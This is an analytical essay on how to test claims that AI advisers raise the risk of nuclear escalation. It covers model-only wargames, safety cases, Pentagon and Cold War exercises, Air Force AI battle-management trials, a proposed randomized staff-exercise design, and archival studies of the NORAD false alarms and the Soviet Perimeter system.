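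League and Dawson agree with Panda and Reddie that games played only by models are better evidence about models than about how people would fight, but the two pairs disagree about whether such games count as wargames. League and Dawson argue that if people and AI will make future decisions together, researchers need to study the AI as well. That seems right, and it leaves less to dispute than the argument over definitions suggests. Both sides could accept a model-only game to test the AI as an adviser, followed by a game with people to see what they do with its advice.

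Using models as stand-ins for leaders would require much stronger evidence. Lamparth and colleagues compared simulated teams of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 players with experts, and the results are not encouraging. A fair test would run the same experiment on people and models and compare how much the treatment changes their behaviour, since a model could match the average human choice and still respond differently from people to the factor the researcher varied. The human results would have to be unpublished, because the model might otherwise have been trained on them.

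Historical scenarios are another possible check, but they have the same weakness. In Napoleonic wargames that League and Dawson ran, France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever the state of the game. They propose starting with an accurate historical scenario and changing it step by step to find when a model stops reciting what happened and starts responding to the situation. This kind of test can't cover the top of the escalation ladder, because there is no human record to compare with.

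### Evidence that an auditor could check

These results matter most to anyone deciding whether to let a model advise a crisis staff. In *Shall We Play a Game?*, Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues (2025) call for more research on the safety and explainability of language models in open-ended wargames, where players are not limited to a menu of actions. Requiring a safety case is one way to make such evidence a condition of use. A safety case is a written argument that a system is safe enough for a stated purpose, backed by evidence that an independent auditor can examine.

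The developer of a crisis adviser would have to name the exact model version, instructions, documents and tools, because Jensen and colleagues warn that a configured system may behave differently from the base model they tested. The evidence would include repeated runs, reworded prompts, several languages, and games with and without a deadline and with and without a goal of winning. The auditor would receive the full records, including failed runs, and could add scenarios the developer had never seen. The safety case should also set limits in advance, such as the largest acceptable share of prompts on which the system recommends a nuclear option in one run and restraint in another. If the system exceeds a limit or the supplier updates the model, the approval lapses until someone repeats the tests.

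## Government exercises with serving officers

An auditor can establish what an AI adviser recommends, but not what a crisis staff will do with the recommendation. To learn that, researchers have to watch the officers who would use the system, and only a government can arrange this because it employs them. These officers already know the real procedures for confirming a suspected attack and reporting it to a commander, whereas volunteers in a university game learn invented ones from a handout.

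Governments also control access to secret information. *Defense Analysis* (2023) is a review of Pentagon wargames by the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Officials told the auditors that government staff had easier access to highly sensitive information and could order military operators to take part. Contractors and outside research centres often lacked this access and could not order anyone to take part. Officials warned that games designed without the relevant secret information could lead players to flawed conclusions.

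The AI systems are just as hard for outsiders to reproduce. In *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, Harper (2026) reports a Pentagon official's statement that more than 100,000 personnel use the system. A university could build an imitation of Maven, but it would struggle to recruit people who use the real one at work, and how much people trust a machine probably depends on that experience.

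The Pentagon distinguishes exercises, which move actual forces and equipment, from wargames, which do not. The distinction is less clear for staff exercises, in which a headquarters follows its normal procedures against a simulated enemy. Staff exercises are the most promising setting for testing AI advice because the staff does much the same work as it would in a war.

### The Pentagon's Cold War games

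Senior American officials used to play crisis games themselves. The Sigma games, which ran from 1962 to 1967, explored how politics, economics and diplomacy would affect military options in Vietnam. Players included McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, and General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. According to War on the Rocks, each game took almost 1,000 hours of work to design and run. The games correctly projected that bombing would fail and that the United States would end up in a long and costly war, but the Hoover Institution finds little evidence that this influenced policy. One correct forecast doesn't show that such games usually forecast well, since people have less reason to remember the ones that were wrong.

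In Proud Prophet (1983), the officials who would have advised on a real nuclear war made the decisions in a simulated one. Frank Jones, a former Pentagon official, reconstructs the game in War Room's *Chinese Nuclear Strategy*. In November 1981, Thomas Schelling discussed the idea with Defence Secretary Caspar Weinberger as a way to test existing war plans under the stress of a crisis. After a year and a half of preparation, several hundred people played around the clock for twelve days, spread over seven weeks. The American side used NATO's actual doctrine and a modified version of the US nuclear war plan. Weinberger and General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, made the final decisions in secret through stand-ins.

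The simulated war began with a Soviet biological attack on Bonn, which NATO took four days to trace. Warsaw Pact forces then invaded and used chemical weapons against air bases. When they started to break through, Weinberger ordered a limited number of low-yield nuclear artillery strikes. The Soviet team replied in kind, and both sides moved on to larger weapons against ports and bridges, and then to strategic weapons against military targets. They explained their actions over a hotline, but neither trusted the other. Finally Weinberger ordered the general nuclear response in NATO's doctrine, which included strikes on urban and industrial targets. Half a billion people died in the simulation.

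The Americans had assumed that the Soviets would accept a ceasefire after limited nuclear strikes. Paul Bracken, who wrote about the game, recalls that Weinberger and Vessey afterwards abandoned early nuclear use and launch on warning.

Proud Prophet is unusually valuable because it used real decision-makers and real plans. However, the general nuclear response was the last of three stages laid down in NATO's doctrine, so the game mainly tested what happens when leaders follow that doctrine. American officials and analysts played the Soviet team, so its massive retaliation shows what US experts expected of Moscow, which may not be what Moscow would have done. The Pentagon has released only a heavily redacted report, so what is known about the game depends largely on the recollections of Bracken and Phillip Karber, who helped create it.

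### Why Cold War players held back

Other official games were less violent. In *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?*, Pauly (2018) used the records of 26 political-military games from 1958 to 1972 to study why no leader has used nuclear weapons since 1945. The players included senior political and military leaders, who explained their decisions in long recorded discussions afterwards. Pauly searched the records for five kinds of reason not to use nuclear weapons, and players could give more than one.

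| Reason for restraint | Games in which players gave it |
|---|---|
| Deterrence: the enemy might retaliate | 12 |
| Practicality: the weapons had no military use in the situation | 9 |
| Reputation | 8 |
| Ethics | 3 |
| Precedent | 1 |

These records don't fit well with the idea of a nuclear taboo, a shared moral rule against using nuclear weapons. Schneider and colleagues saw the restraint in the International Crisis Wargame as a sign that the taboo remains strong, yet Pauly's players seldom mentioned ethics. But people may follow a moral rule without stating it, especially among officers discussing targets. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021), a study of games at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s, describes this possibility in its title.

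Ludvik (2019), in *Article Review 120*, admires Pauly's use of the records but questions how much they can prove. Deterrence was the only reason given in five games and practicality in one. Reputation, ethics and precedent always appeared alongside other reasons, so the records can't show whether any of them would have been enough on its own. Ludvik also finds about a quarter of Pauly's coding decisions debatable. In one game, players said they saw no real role for nuclear weapons and also worried about escalation, but Pauly coded this only as deterrence.

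The scenarios are a more serious problem, because Pauly's appendix describes most of them in only a few words. One is described only as a "Poland crisis". If it resembled the Soviet invasions of Hungary in 1956 or Czechoslovakia in 1968, when NATO did not intervene, it would be unsurprising that the players didn't use nuclear weapons. The DETEX game is more informative. Its designers tried to make small tactical weapons look as attractive and safe as possible, but the American players still couldn't see how nuclear bombing would deter further attacks.

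Pauly also found that these senior players were much more cautious than Stanford undergraduates who played similar games in the 1960s. If that still holds, studies of students or the public will overstate how often leaders would use nuclear weapons, but not necessarily how much AI changes that frequency.

### What stops an exercise from being a test

An exercise that takes eighteen months to prepare is unlikely to be repeated with one feature changed. Most exercises also exist to train people. If the aim is to practise releasing nuclear weapons, the exercise has to reach that point whatever its commanders would prefer, so a count of how often such exercises "went nuclear" would measure the scriptwriters' decisions. NATO designed Able Archer 83, held in November 1983, to practise nuclear release. According to after-action reports published by the National Security Archive, NATO's supreme commander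 decided before the exercise began to reduce the level of nuclear exchange. It ended after a second round of simulated nuclear strikes.

The sponsor may also want a particular answer. Officials told GAO that some of the Pentagon's own wargame teams might slant their results to avoid embarrassing a sponsor or contradicting senior leaders. Contractors have a financial reason to please the sponsor, and one command suspected that an aerospace company had used a wargame to promote systems it was selling. *The US Military Rigged a War Game*, a hostile account in a newsletter, describes a game in which the organisers forbade the enemy commander to think adaptively and assumed that all the American weapons would work perfectly. A test of an AI aid could be biased in similar ways if the office that bought the aid also ran the exercise.

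Rank also affects how officers play. Weinberger hid his part in Proud Prophet partly because he believed players would behave differently if they knew about it. Officers whose superiors are watching may choose whatever looks decisive, or follow the manual. They may also be reluctant to reject advice from a system that a general has just praised.

Even an honest exercise can leave out the causes researchers want to study. Anderson (2022), in *The Value of Nuclear Crisis Simulations*, observes that Pentagon wargames are often narrow in scope and that discussions of deterrence focus on hardware and neglect psychology. *Politically unthinkable*, a study of Cold War debates about a Soviet first strike, argues that scenarios of nuclear use should include the political obstacles leaders would face. The fog of war is also hard to reproduce. Eliahu Niewood, who directs studies and analysis for the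 Department of the Air Force, said in November 2026 that it "is not something we really know how to incorporate", even on the American side. He said AI might help by simulating individual commanders (Losey, 2026, *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames*). Johnson's theory of inadvertent escalation depends heavily on that fog, so a game with perfect information would miss much of the danger he describes.

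### The audit of Pentagon wargames

Analysts could compensate for one-off games by comparing many of them, but GAO found that this was difficult at the Pentagon. No single office oversaw all its wargames. The Joint Staff kept a central repository, but most sponsors did not have to contribute to it, and some officials thought nobody maintained it any more. Other officials found it hard to navigate and said it lacked consistent reporting standards. The Army, the Navy and the Joint Staff stored data in separate systems and had only begun to link those systems.

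GAO was less critical of the guidance on how to run a good game. It found ten quality frameworks in use, which shared thirteen principles covering design, conduct and analysis. But the services had no standard education or qualifications for the people who ran wargames. GAO relied mainly on interviews, documents and observation, so its report is better evidence about the wargaming system than about whether any particular game was sound.

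The Pentagon agreed with all ten of GAO's recommendations. GAO has since closed three, after the Navy, Air Force and Space Force set standards for their wargaming staff. The other seven remain open. They include common standards for reporting data and a master calendar of upcoming games, and the Pentagon had given no update on either as of December 2025. Both would help with research on AI. Analysts can combine results from several commands only if the commands record alerts and decisions in the same way, and analysts need to know about an exercise in advance to add an experiment to it.

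### AI aids in front of command staffs

The US Air Force has come closest to a controlled comparison, in a series called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). In each two-week event, six companies and a team of military programmers build AI tools. Serving air battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight, test the tools in simulated combat. A later event, called MASH, chained three kinds of tool together.

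| Event | What the AI did | Early results |
|---|---|---|
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Ranked the weapons available to destroy a target | Recommendations sixteen times faster, with thirty times as many options |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | Drafted courses of action | Under a minute, against about 19 minutes for people; 97 per cent of the best systems' plans were viable, against 48 per cent of people's |
| MASH, May 2026 | Identified objects, matched weapons to them and drafted plans | Faster decisions; one officer's team handled five or six tasks in the time one had taken |

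The DASH 2 results come from the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) and from DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*. Crews first worked without AI while an Air Force research laboratory recorded their performance and workload, which provided a baseline. But the crews had more practice by the time they used the tools, which could explain some of the improvement. Programmers also often sat beside the crews and rewrote the software between simulations, which is a sensible way to develop a product but makes the final comparison hard to interpret.

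*Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026), written for the Air Force, reports figures from DASH 3 that compare the best AI systems with typical human performance. It would be fairer to compare average AI performance with average human performance. British and Canadian officers also took part in DASH 3. One American lieutenant, who arrived sceptical, said that seeing the AI produce "about 80% solutions" had increased her trust. This fits the suggestion by Wehsener and colleagues that familiarity reduces distrust, though she is only one officer, quoted in a press release.

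The officer's comment about MASH, in DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools in latest battle management*, bears on claim (b), about speed. The AI saved the team time, but in this account the team used that time to complete more tasks, not to deliberate for longer. The Air Force colonel in charge says the aim is to prepare better options for commanders, who might use the time differently, but the published results don't include how long anyone deliberated.

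Other commands have brought AI into larger games. Defense One's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise* (2025) reported that Indo-Pacific Command planned to use a system called Thunderforge in its annual Pacific Sentry staff exercise. The command tested some of the system's functions in a tabletop exercise that June, according to an IEEE Spectrum article quoted in beSpacific's *Thunderforge Brings AI Agents to Wargames*. Thunderforge's software agents criticise war plans and look for weaknesses that human planners have missed. A separate digital wargame, which the command calls JWX25, tested AI tools for logistics and for coordinating a battle, and collected qualitative data.

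In November 2025, NATO ran the experiment Frontlines of Rasputitsa to test whether people and AI could work together in wargames. The wargame's director said it had integrated AI "into all aspects of wargaming simultaneously", according to the NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *From Strategy to Code* (2025). That may reveal many practical problems at once, but if the players had behaved differently, nobody could have said which use of AI was responsible. In March 2026, the US Air Force held GE 26, a two-week game with more than 150 participants and an AI-enabled system named WarMatrix. The game was meant to test concepts, capabilities and the design of forces, according to the U.S. Air Force's *USAF GE 26 showcases new AI-enabled WarMatrix wargaming capability*.

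None of these published accounts includes a measure of escalation. The DASH and MASH results concern the speed, number and quality of options in conventional air combat, but a tactically valid plan can still provoke a nuclear-armed enemy. ExecutiveGov reports that the DASH organisers intend successful tools to move to classified networks for operational use, so the tools may reach real operations before anyone has studied this risk.

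### An experiment inside a scheduled exercise

The Air Force already has much of what an experiment on escalation would need, including a baseline without AI and a laboratory to collect the data. Researchers could add the rest to an exercise that would take place anyway, such as the Power wargame. U.S. Strategic Command, the headquarters responsible for American nuclear forces, ran this wargame for the sixth time in 2026. For four days, leaders from the military, other parts of government and allied countries played assigned roles in regional scenarios.

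The organisers would set aside one day and divide the staff into, say, eight parallel cells, each with intelligence and operations officers and its own commander. If all eight reported to the same general, the study would have only one decision-maker, who would also see the results with and without AI. Analysts would assign officers to cells at random within each speciality, so that one cell didn't end up with all the experienced intelligence officers.

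Each cell would work through two episodes during a conventional war with a nuclear-armed rival. In one, the rival launches a small missile attack. In the other, a sensor fault produces data that look like an attack. Every cell receives the same warning data at the same times. For one episode it also has an AI aid that combines the data and recommends a response, and for the other it has only its usual tools. The analysts draw lots to give two cells each of these schedules:

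| Cells | Morning | Afternoon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Attack, with AI aid | False alarm, without |
| 3 and 4 | Attack, without | False alarm, with AI aid |
| 5 and 6 | False alarm, with AI aid | Attack, without |
| 7 and 8 | False alarm, without | Attack, with AI aid |

The study needs both a false alarm and a real attack because a staff that treats every warning as an attack would do well if tested only on the real one. If cells with the aid raise nuclear alerts more often than cells without it in both episodes, the aid has made them quicker to assume an attack. If they raise alerts less often in the false alarm and just as often in the real attack, the aid has helped them tell the two apart.

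This schedule also lets every officer practise with the aid, so the host doesn't have to sacrifice training. The main drawback is that habits may carry over from the morning to the afternoon. Analysts can check for this by looking at the morning results alone, although that halves the data.

The officers' "usual tools" may already include AI. If they rely on Maven every day, they might do badly without it because they aren't used to working that way. A fairer comparison is between their present equipment and the same equipment with the new aid added. The aid's software must stay the same throughout, unlike the tools in DASH, and officers should train on it beforehand. The analysts could also test the aid in advance on several possible false alarms and pick one that it misreads, so that the cells face a real machine error. Later exercises should use false alarms that it reads correctly, or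 the study will make the aid look more dangerous than it is.

Rautenbach argues that changes in information flow, confidence and available time may matter more than fully autonomous weapons. During an exercise, computers can record when each warning arrives, which data the officers open, when the staff briefs the commander and when the commander decides. These logs would cover information flow and available time, and each commander could state a level of confidence before deciding.

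Measuring the total time to a decision isn't enough, because faster staff work can leave either more or less time for discussion. Suppose a staff without the aid takes 12 minutes to prepare its briefing, and the commander decides at minute 20, after 8 minutes of discussion. The aid cuts preparation to 2 minutes. If the commander still decides at minute 20, discussion lasts 18 minutes, and AI has provided more time to think. If the commander decides at minute 5, discussion lasts only 3 minutes, as claim (b) predicts.

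Commanders must be free to make their own choices during the episodes, even if the wider exercise follows a script. When an episode ends, the exercise director can return all the cells to the same point in the story, and the headquarters can go on to practise its planned procedures. The messages should stay on a closed network. After Able Archer, a US Air Force report expressed concern that personnel had referred to B-52 flights as "strikes" over communications that the Soviets might have overheard.

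Outside analysts should register the plan, keep the list of which cells had the aid, and code the decisions without consulting it. They would need security clearances but shouldn't work for the office that bought the software. Federally funded research centres are one option, since they can refuse work when a sponsor compromises their objectivity. The officers' superiors should receive only combined results, so that no officer's choices affect their promotion. Many of the results might be publishable, because the sensitive parts of wargame records tend to be weapons capabilities. Ludvik notes that declassifiers of the Cold War games withheld such details rather than the players' decisions and deliberations.

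A study of nuclear alerts would need roughly 90 teams per group, far more than eight cells, so several commands would have to repeat the day over a number of years. Discussion time in minutes is a finer measure than a yes-or-no alert, so a large change in it could show up much sooner.

For that reason, such an exercise would test claim (b) best, particularly its first step, from AI to lost time. Testing the second step, from lost time to escalation, would again require a group with the shorter deadline but no aid. The exercise would also provide evidence on claim (a), about AI advice, because it would show what officers do with a system they might really use. It would need a human-advice arm, like the one in the three-arm wargame, to isolate the machine's influence.

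A test of claim (c), about confidence in finding enemy launchers, could use classified estimates of what the sensors can do. Organisers would have to make clear that any altered estimate was fictional, since planners might otherwise carry it back to their jobs. An encounter with an uncrewed ship could test part of claim (e). Claim (d) suits these exercises least, because it is mainly about peacetime policy, which the officers in the cells don't make.

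Serving officers don't give the order to use nuclear weapons. Without senior civilians, the experiment could measure the advice that would reach a president and how quickly it would arrive, but not what the president would do with it. Anderson wants senior civilians to take part in crisis simulations because they need the education, and their presence would also improve the evidence.

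## Archival studies of earlier decisions to automate warning and launch

An exercise can show how officers use a machine their government has already given them, but not why the government wanted it or how it decided what the machine would be allowed to do. Claim (d), that governments automate or pre-delegate launch because they fear losing their command systems, is about those choices. They usually take years, though teams in the International Crisis Wargame made them in an afternoon. Governments have been making them since the 1950s, and some of the records are now in the same archives where Pauly found his Cold War wargames.

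### Counting decisions instead of scares

Most writing about old warning systems focuses on near-accidents. Cases are included because they frightened someone, so this writing leaves out the days when the same equipment worked, or failed without alarming anyone. It therefore can't show how often automation leads to trouble.

*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), written by two US senators after a run of false alarms, covers some of the days that collections of near-accidents leave out. It describes three levels of emergency telephone conference between American command posts. Duty officers hold a missile display conference to look at a possible launch. A threat assessment conference brings in senior people such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and a missile attack conference brings in the president. In the eighteen months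 to June 1980 there were 3,703 routine display conferences and another 147 about detections that might have threatened North America. Four cases reached the second level and none reached the third. A collection of near-accidents would include only those four, about one in a thousand cases.

Even this count lacks data on computer and communications faults, which matter most for studying automation. Almost all of those conferences began when a sensor detected something physical. Officials thought that computers or communications equipment also sent out false data two or three times a year, but nobody kept records of such faults before June 1980.

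An archival study of automation would therefore use as its unit of analysis each decision to automate a task, delegate it, or keep a human check. Researchers would list the warning and launch systems that a government considered in a given period and draw cases from that list, including proposals the government rejected. If the study left out rejected proposals, it would include only frightened governments that automated, and claim (d) would look true no matter how often other frightened governments had refused to automate.

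### Stating the evidence beforehand

Process tracing tests a causal claim within a single case. The researcher works out which steps the claim requires and which documents each step should have left behind, then looks for those documents. As with a pre-registered experiment, the researcher has to write down these predictions before searching, because almost any archive contains a sentence that seems to fit a theory in hindsight.

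| Claim | Records to expect if it is right | Records that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| (b) Speed | Logs in which staff raise an alert before comparing the warning with other data, for want of time | Logs in which staff check first; evidence that the new machine gave leaders more minutes |
| (d) Fear for command systems | Papers from before the decision in which officials want automatic or pre-delegated launch because they may lose the command links | Papers in which officials share the fear but protect the links instead, or automate for another reason |

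How much a document counts depends on how likely it would be if the claim were false. In symbols,

odds after = odds before × P(document | claim true) / P(document | claim false)

Suppose a memo in which officials asked for automatic launch because they feared losing command would exist in 60 per cent of cases where claim (d) is right and 10 per cent where it is wrong. Finding the memo multiplies the odds that the claim is right by six, which raises a researcher's confidence from 50 per cent to 86 per cent. Searching a complete archive without finding it multiplies the odds by 0.4/0.9, which lowers confidence from 50 per cent to 31 per cent.

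Nuclear archives are never complete, and secrecy mainly weakens the evidence that would refute a claim. If censors have released only one such memo in four, regardless of content, finding one still multiplies the odds that the claim is true by six. But failing to find one multiplies those odds by 0.85/0.975, which lowers confidence only from 50 to 47 per cent.

These probabilities are judgements, and two scholars may disagree about them, but writing them down shows where they differ. Researchers will struggle to predict what happened in a famous incident without being influenced by what they already know. For records that are still closed, they can register what they expect to find before a request to open them is granted.

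### The American warning computers

The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US-Canadian headquarters, collects and analyzes satellite and radar data for the other command posts. It began planning a new computer system, the 427M, as soon as its complex inside Cheyenne Mountain, Colorado, opened in 1966. According to GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), the aim was to process more information more reliably. Nothing in the audit suggests that fear of losing the command links drove the purchase, so it gives claim (d) no support. The case is also a weak test of that claim, because nobody proposed letting the 427M launch weapons.

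NORAD wanted different computers from the ones the Air Force was buying for it. In 1970 the Air Force and the Joint Chiefs told NORAD to use standard military computers that did not fully meet its needs. NORAD's commander asked three times, without success, for the programme office to move to Colorado, where he could watch it. NORAD also asked for a separate computer on which to test software, but the request failed for lack of funds, according to *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), the National Security Archive's guide to the declassified papers. The Air Force accepted the system in September 1979, despite what GAO calls its deficiencies.

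On 9 November a simulated Soviet attack, part of a software test, appeared on the live warning display. NORAD sent up ten fighters, and the president's airborne command post took off without him. The defence secretary, Harold Brown, described the response in a report attached to Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), a White House memo. Within sixty seconds, officials at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, had noticed inconsistencies. The display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles, but the radars that should have detected them showed none. Brown wrote that the conference rejected the warning in under six minutes and that no nuclear forces went on higher alert. An Air Force history page, *November 9, 1979*, gives the time taken to reject the warning as eight minutes.

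Brown's report, written within a fortnight, deserves more weight on timing than the more alarming and often repeated story in the 1996 memoir of Robert Gates, later head of the CIA. Brown did, however, have a reason to make the system look sound. Gates wrote, second-hand and years later, that Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, learned by telephone at three in the morning of an all-out attack. In his account, Brzezinski was a minute from waking Carter when his military assistant, William Odom, rang to say it was false. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) shows that Odom had taken a four o'clock call about a different false alarm on 3 October, so the memoir may have combined two events.

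### What the operators did in June 1980

The next failure is the best-documented case of people responding to a false warning from a machine. NORAD continuously sent the other command posts a message to check that its lines were open. The message had the format of a real attack warning, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. A faulty chip began replacing some zeros with twos. NORAD's staff couldn't see the error because their own screens got the data by another route and nothing showed them the outgoing messages.

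*Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) reconstructs the events of the night of 3 June from several official accounts, which conflict in places.

| Eastern time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 02:25 | SAC's screen shows 2 submarine-launched missiles, and 200 eighteen seconds later |
| 02:27 | SAC orders bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft to start engines |
| 02:28 | NORAD reports that no sensor has detected a launch |
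| 02:31 | SAC's screen shows 2,020 intercontinental missiles |
| 02:37 | The Pentagon's screen shows 200 submarine-launched missiles |
| 02:39 | The Pentagon's duty officer convenes a missile display conference |
| 02:40 | NORAD assesses the data as false |
| 02:49 | The duty officer raises the call to a threat assessment conference |
| 02:51 | Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
| 02:54 | NORAD gives a formal "no" |
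| 02:57 | The conference ends, and SAC ends its alert a minute later |

The documents suggest that SAC had crews running to their aircraft within two minutes because of standing instructions, although the speed seems to fit claim (b). In the Secretary of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), Brown told Carter that SAC took these steps even when it knew the data were ambiguous. Its duty officer had instructions to alert the crews at any indication of an attack. Planners had written these rules years earlier because a missile from a nearby submarine would leave the bombers only minutes to escape. Only Hart and Goldwater report that SAC telephoned NORAD about the display and heard that there was no sign of a launch. If that call came before the order, SAC started the engines even though its check had found no sign of a launch.

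The later part of the night fits claim (b) even less well. By 02:49 the staff had been looking at the screens for 24 minutes and, according to Hart and Goldwater, staff at every command post were convinced that the data were false. The duty officer still raised the level of the conference, and an aircraft took off as a result. The senators explain this as a way to close the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. The 2023 reconstruction calls that explanation "way too generous" and concludes that the staff followed the checklist over their own judgement. If so, they escalated because it was the next step on the list, not because of a time limit.

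On 6 June NORAD ran the computers in the same configuration to try to reproduce the fault, and it recurred. A software fix meant to catch the error failed to detect it. SAC had learned three days earlier that the system produced false missile warnings, but it sent its crews out again and continued its alert for 13 minutes after the display conference closed.

There is also strong evidence on the other side. On both days staff rejected the warning, SAC's bombers stayed on the ground, and no missile attack conference took place. Hart and Goldwater write that the officers were so sure the warnings were false because no sensor had detected a missile, the numbers on the screens followed no sensible pattern, and different command posts were seeing different attacks. After the incidents, SAC changed its rule so that under most conditions the duty officer had to compare NORAD's data with data directly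 from the sensors before alerting the crews. The government had time for this extra check, which means it had more time than the old rule allowed for.

### Sagan's objection

Brown thought the 1979 alarm had vindicated the system, since people caught the machine's mistake. The political scientist Scott Sagan studied the records of this and many other incidents for *The Limits of Safety* (1993) and reached a gloomier conclusion. He compared two theories. According to the first, organisations can run dangerous technology safely with enough training, discipline and back-up equipment. According to the second, some accidents are "normal" in complicated systems whose parts affect one another quickly, and back-up equipment adds new ways to fail. American nuclear forces were a favourable case for the first theory because they had money, discipline and strong reasons to be careful. Sagan still found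 many problems, including false warnings during the Cuban Missile Crisis that had remained almost unknown for decades.

The line-check message illustrates his point. It was meant to make the warning system more dependable, but it allowed a faulty chip to generate a false warning of attack.

Sagan also argues, according to the National Security Archive's summary, that officials preferred blaming a 46-cent chip or a wrongly loaded tape to asking how they had designed the system. The record supports him on the tape. Reporters heard that somebody had loaded the wrong one, but NORAD's commander later admitted that nobody could replicate how the test software had reached the live display. Sagan also found a mistake in the official explanation to NATO allies, which said that the fighters had taken off because of an earlier alert, when there had been none. A declassified cable is evidence of what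 officials told one another, but a coder still has to check whether it was true.

Sagan's most worrying argument is that the same errors could have ended worse during a political crisis, or if they had coincided with a Soviet missile test. Archival evidence makes the second possibility plausible. On 14 March 1980, less than three months before the chip failed, a real Soviet missile launch in the Pacific appeared to threaten Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. A White House memo in the National Security Archive's collection shows that the conference about the launch ended within five minutes, and that SAC had changed its readiness two minutes before it began. But there is no known case of such an error coinciding with a real launch, so the archive can't show how the staff would have behaved.

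### Perimeter, the system the Soviets half-automated

The Soviet Union provides the best test of claim (d). In the 1980s Soviet planners feared that an American strike would kill the leadership and cut its links to the missiles. In response, the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a set of well-protected command rockets that would fly over the country transmitting launch orders to the missiles still in their silos. A researcher coding this case would need to determine who, or what, could fire the command rockets.

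The main primary source is a set of interviews that John Hines conducted for a Pentagon contractor during and after the collapse of the Soviet Union. In Hines, Mishulovich and Shull's *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (1995), the missile engineer Viktor Surikov says that he and his subordinates designed a fully automatic trigger, the "Dead Hand". Seismic, light and radiation sensors would fire the rockets if the leaders were dead or out of contact. The director of his institute and the Communist Party secretary in charge of military industry approved the design, but Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, chief of the General Staff, rejected it, apparently after September 1984, on the advice of General Korobushin.

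Andrian Danilevich, a general who advised Akhromeev, told Hines that the idea of full automation was dropped because it could have caused an accidental nuclear war. In the same interview, however, he described a rocket that gave an automatic signal once seismic readings showed a massive strike. Rijmenants (2010) summarises a third interview, with the Central Committee adviser Vitalii Kataev, who spoke of the Dead Hand as one of two triggers on the command missiles and evidently thought it was real.

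Most later accounts put people back in. The journalist David Hoffman, in an interview on Daily Kos (2009), describes three or four duty officers in a buried concrete globe outside Moscow with a checklist. If someone had switched the system on, contact with the leadership had gone and there was evidence of nuclear explosions, they could launch. Valery Yarynich, who helped build Perimeter, also denied that it was wholly automatic, according to ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?*

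On this evidence, claim (d) is about half right. The motive it names, fear of losing the command system, did lead the Soviet Union to pre-delegate authority to start a nuclear retaliation to a few junior officers, with sensors to indicate when. But the same fear did not lead the leadership to adopt a machine that launched by itself, which engineers and industrial officials wanted and the armed forces refused. Danilevich adds that the Soviet Union also bought mobile missiles, missile submarines and several redundant command centres, which is the "protect the links" answer that would count against the claim. He also offers a rival motive, saying that the Americans had a similar rocket system first and "we built the same type".

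According to a Wired article quoted in WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again*, Yarynich and a colleague, who helped build Perimeter, also said it was meant to restrain their own side, which is contrary to the usual fear of such machines. A leader who knows that retaliation is certain can wait to see whether a warning is real. This reasoning is sound, but designers have an incentive to describe their work this way, so a document from the 1980s stating the system's purpose would be stronger evidence than their recollections.

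### Launch under attack

Launch under attack means firing missiles after sensors report an enemy strike but before its warheads land. Anyone who accepts claim (b) should worry most about this policy, because it ties an irreversible decision to the speed of a warning system.

In the United States, Bruce Blair, a missile officer turned scholar, argued that launch on warning became part of war planning in the late 1970s and weakened an older safeguard, the requirement to confirm that an attack was under way or had already happened. Officials had discussed the idea since at least January 1971, the date of a State Department memo called "Thoughts on Launch-on-warning" that is listed in the National Security Archive's *Able Archer 83 Onsite Finding Aid* (2014). To test Blair's argument, a researcher would compare the written rules for confirming an attack before and after launch on warning entered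 the plans. The comparison would support him only if the rules became looser.

The public rules from 1980 were stricter than earlier ones, but they came right after an embarrassment and applied more to bombers than to missiles. In addition to the new check at SAC, the Pentagon required NORAD's commander to determine that the country was under attack before anyone went beyond basic precautions. Hart and Goldwater recommended keeping the people who judge whether an attack is happening separate from those who respond to it. They called this an "intuitive conclusion" that everybody shared but hardly anyone had studied.

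Danilevich's account of the Soviet side fits poorly with the simple version of claim (b). In interviews with Hines and colleagues, he says that crews in the 1960s needed five or six hours to fuel a missile and attach its warhead. A country with such missiles could not wait for the enemy to strike, so their slowness favoured striking first. By 1970 the Soviet Union had a missile that was ready in a minute or two, which made waiting possible. Early radars gave five or ten minutes' warning and could register a flock of geese as an attack, so the military devised a procedure that required several people to take part in the decision. He thought better sensors and faster missiles allowed time for a whole quorum of leaders to gather, where once there had been a minute or two.

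American warning times also lengthened, from about 15 minutes with the radars of the early 1960s to between 25 and 30 with satellites. Submarines shortened them, since their missiles might leave only three to seven minutes. Whether technology gave leaders more time to think therefore depended on the technology, so claim (b) would be better if it specified the technology and the warning time in minutes.

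### A coding sheet

Scholars can compare cases only if they record the same information about each. The sheet below rates the machine's task from 0 to 4. At 0, people do everything; at 1, the machine gathers, processes or displays data; at 2, it recommends an action or alerts people that the conditions for one have been met; at 3, it acts unless someone stops it; and at 4, it acts alone. The sheet records launch authority on a separate line because a government can pre-delegate that authority without any automation.

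| Item | What to record | Example: NORAD's 427M computers |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | System, dates, and whether the government automated, delegated or refused | Automated the processing and sending of warnings; planned from 1966, accepted September 1979 |
| Who wanted it | Offices for and against | NORAD wanted new computers; the Joint Chiefs and Air Force chose a type that did not fully meet its needs |
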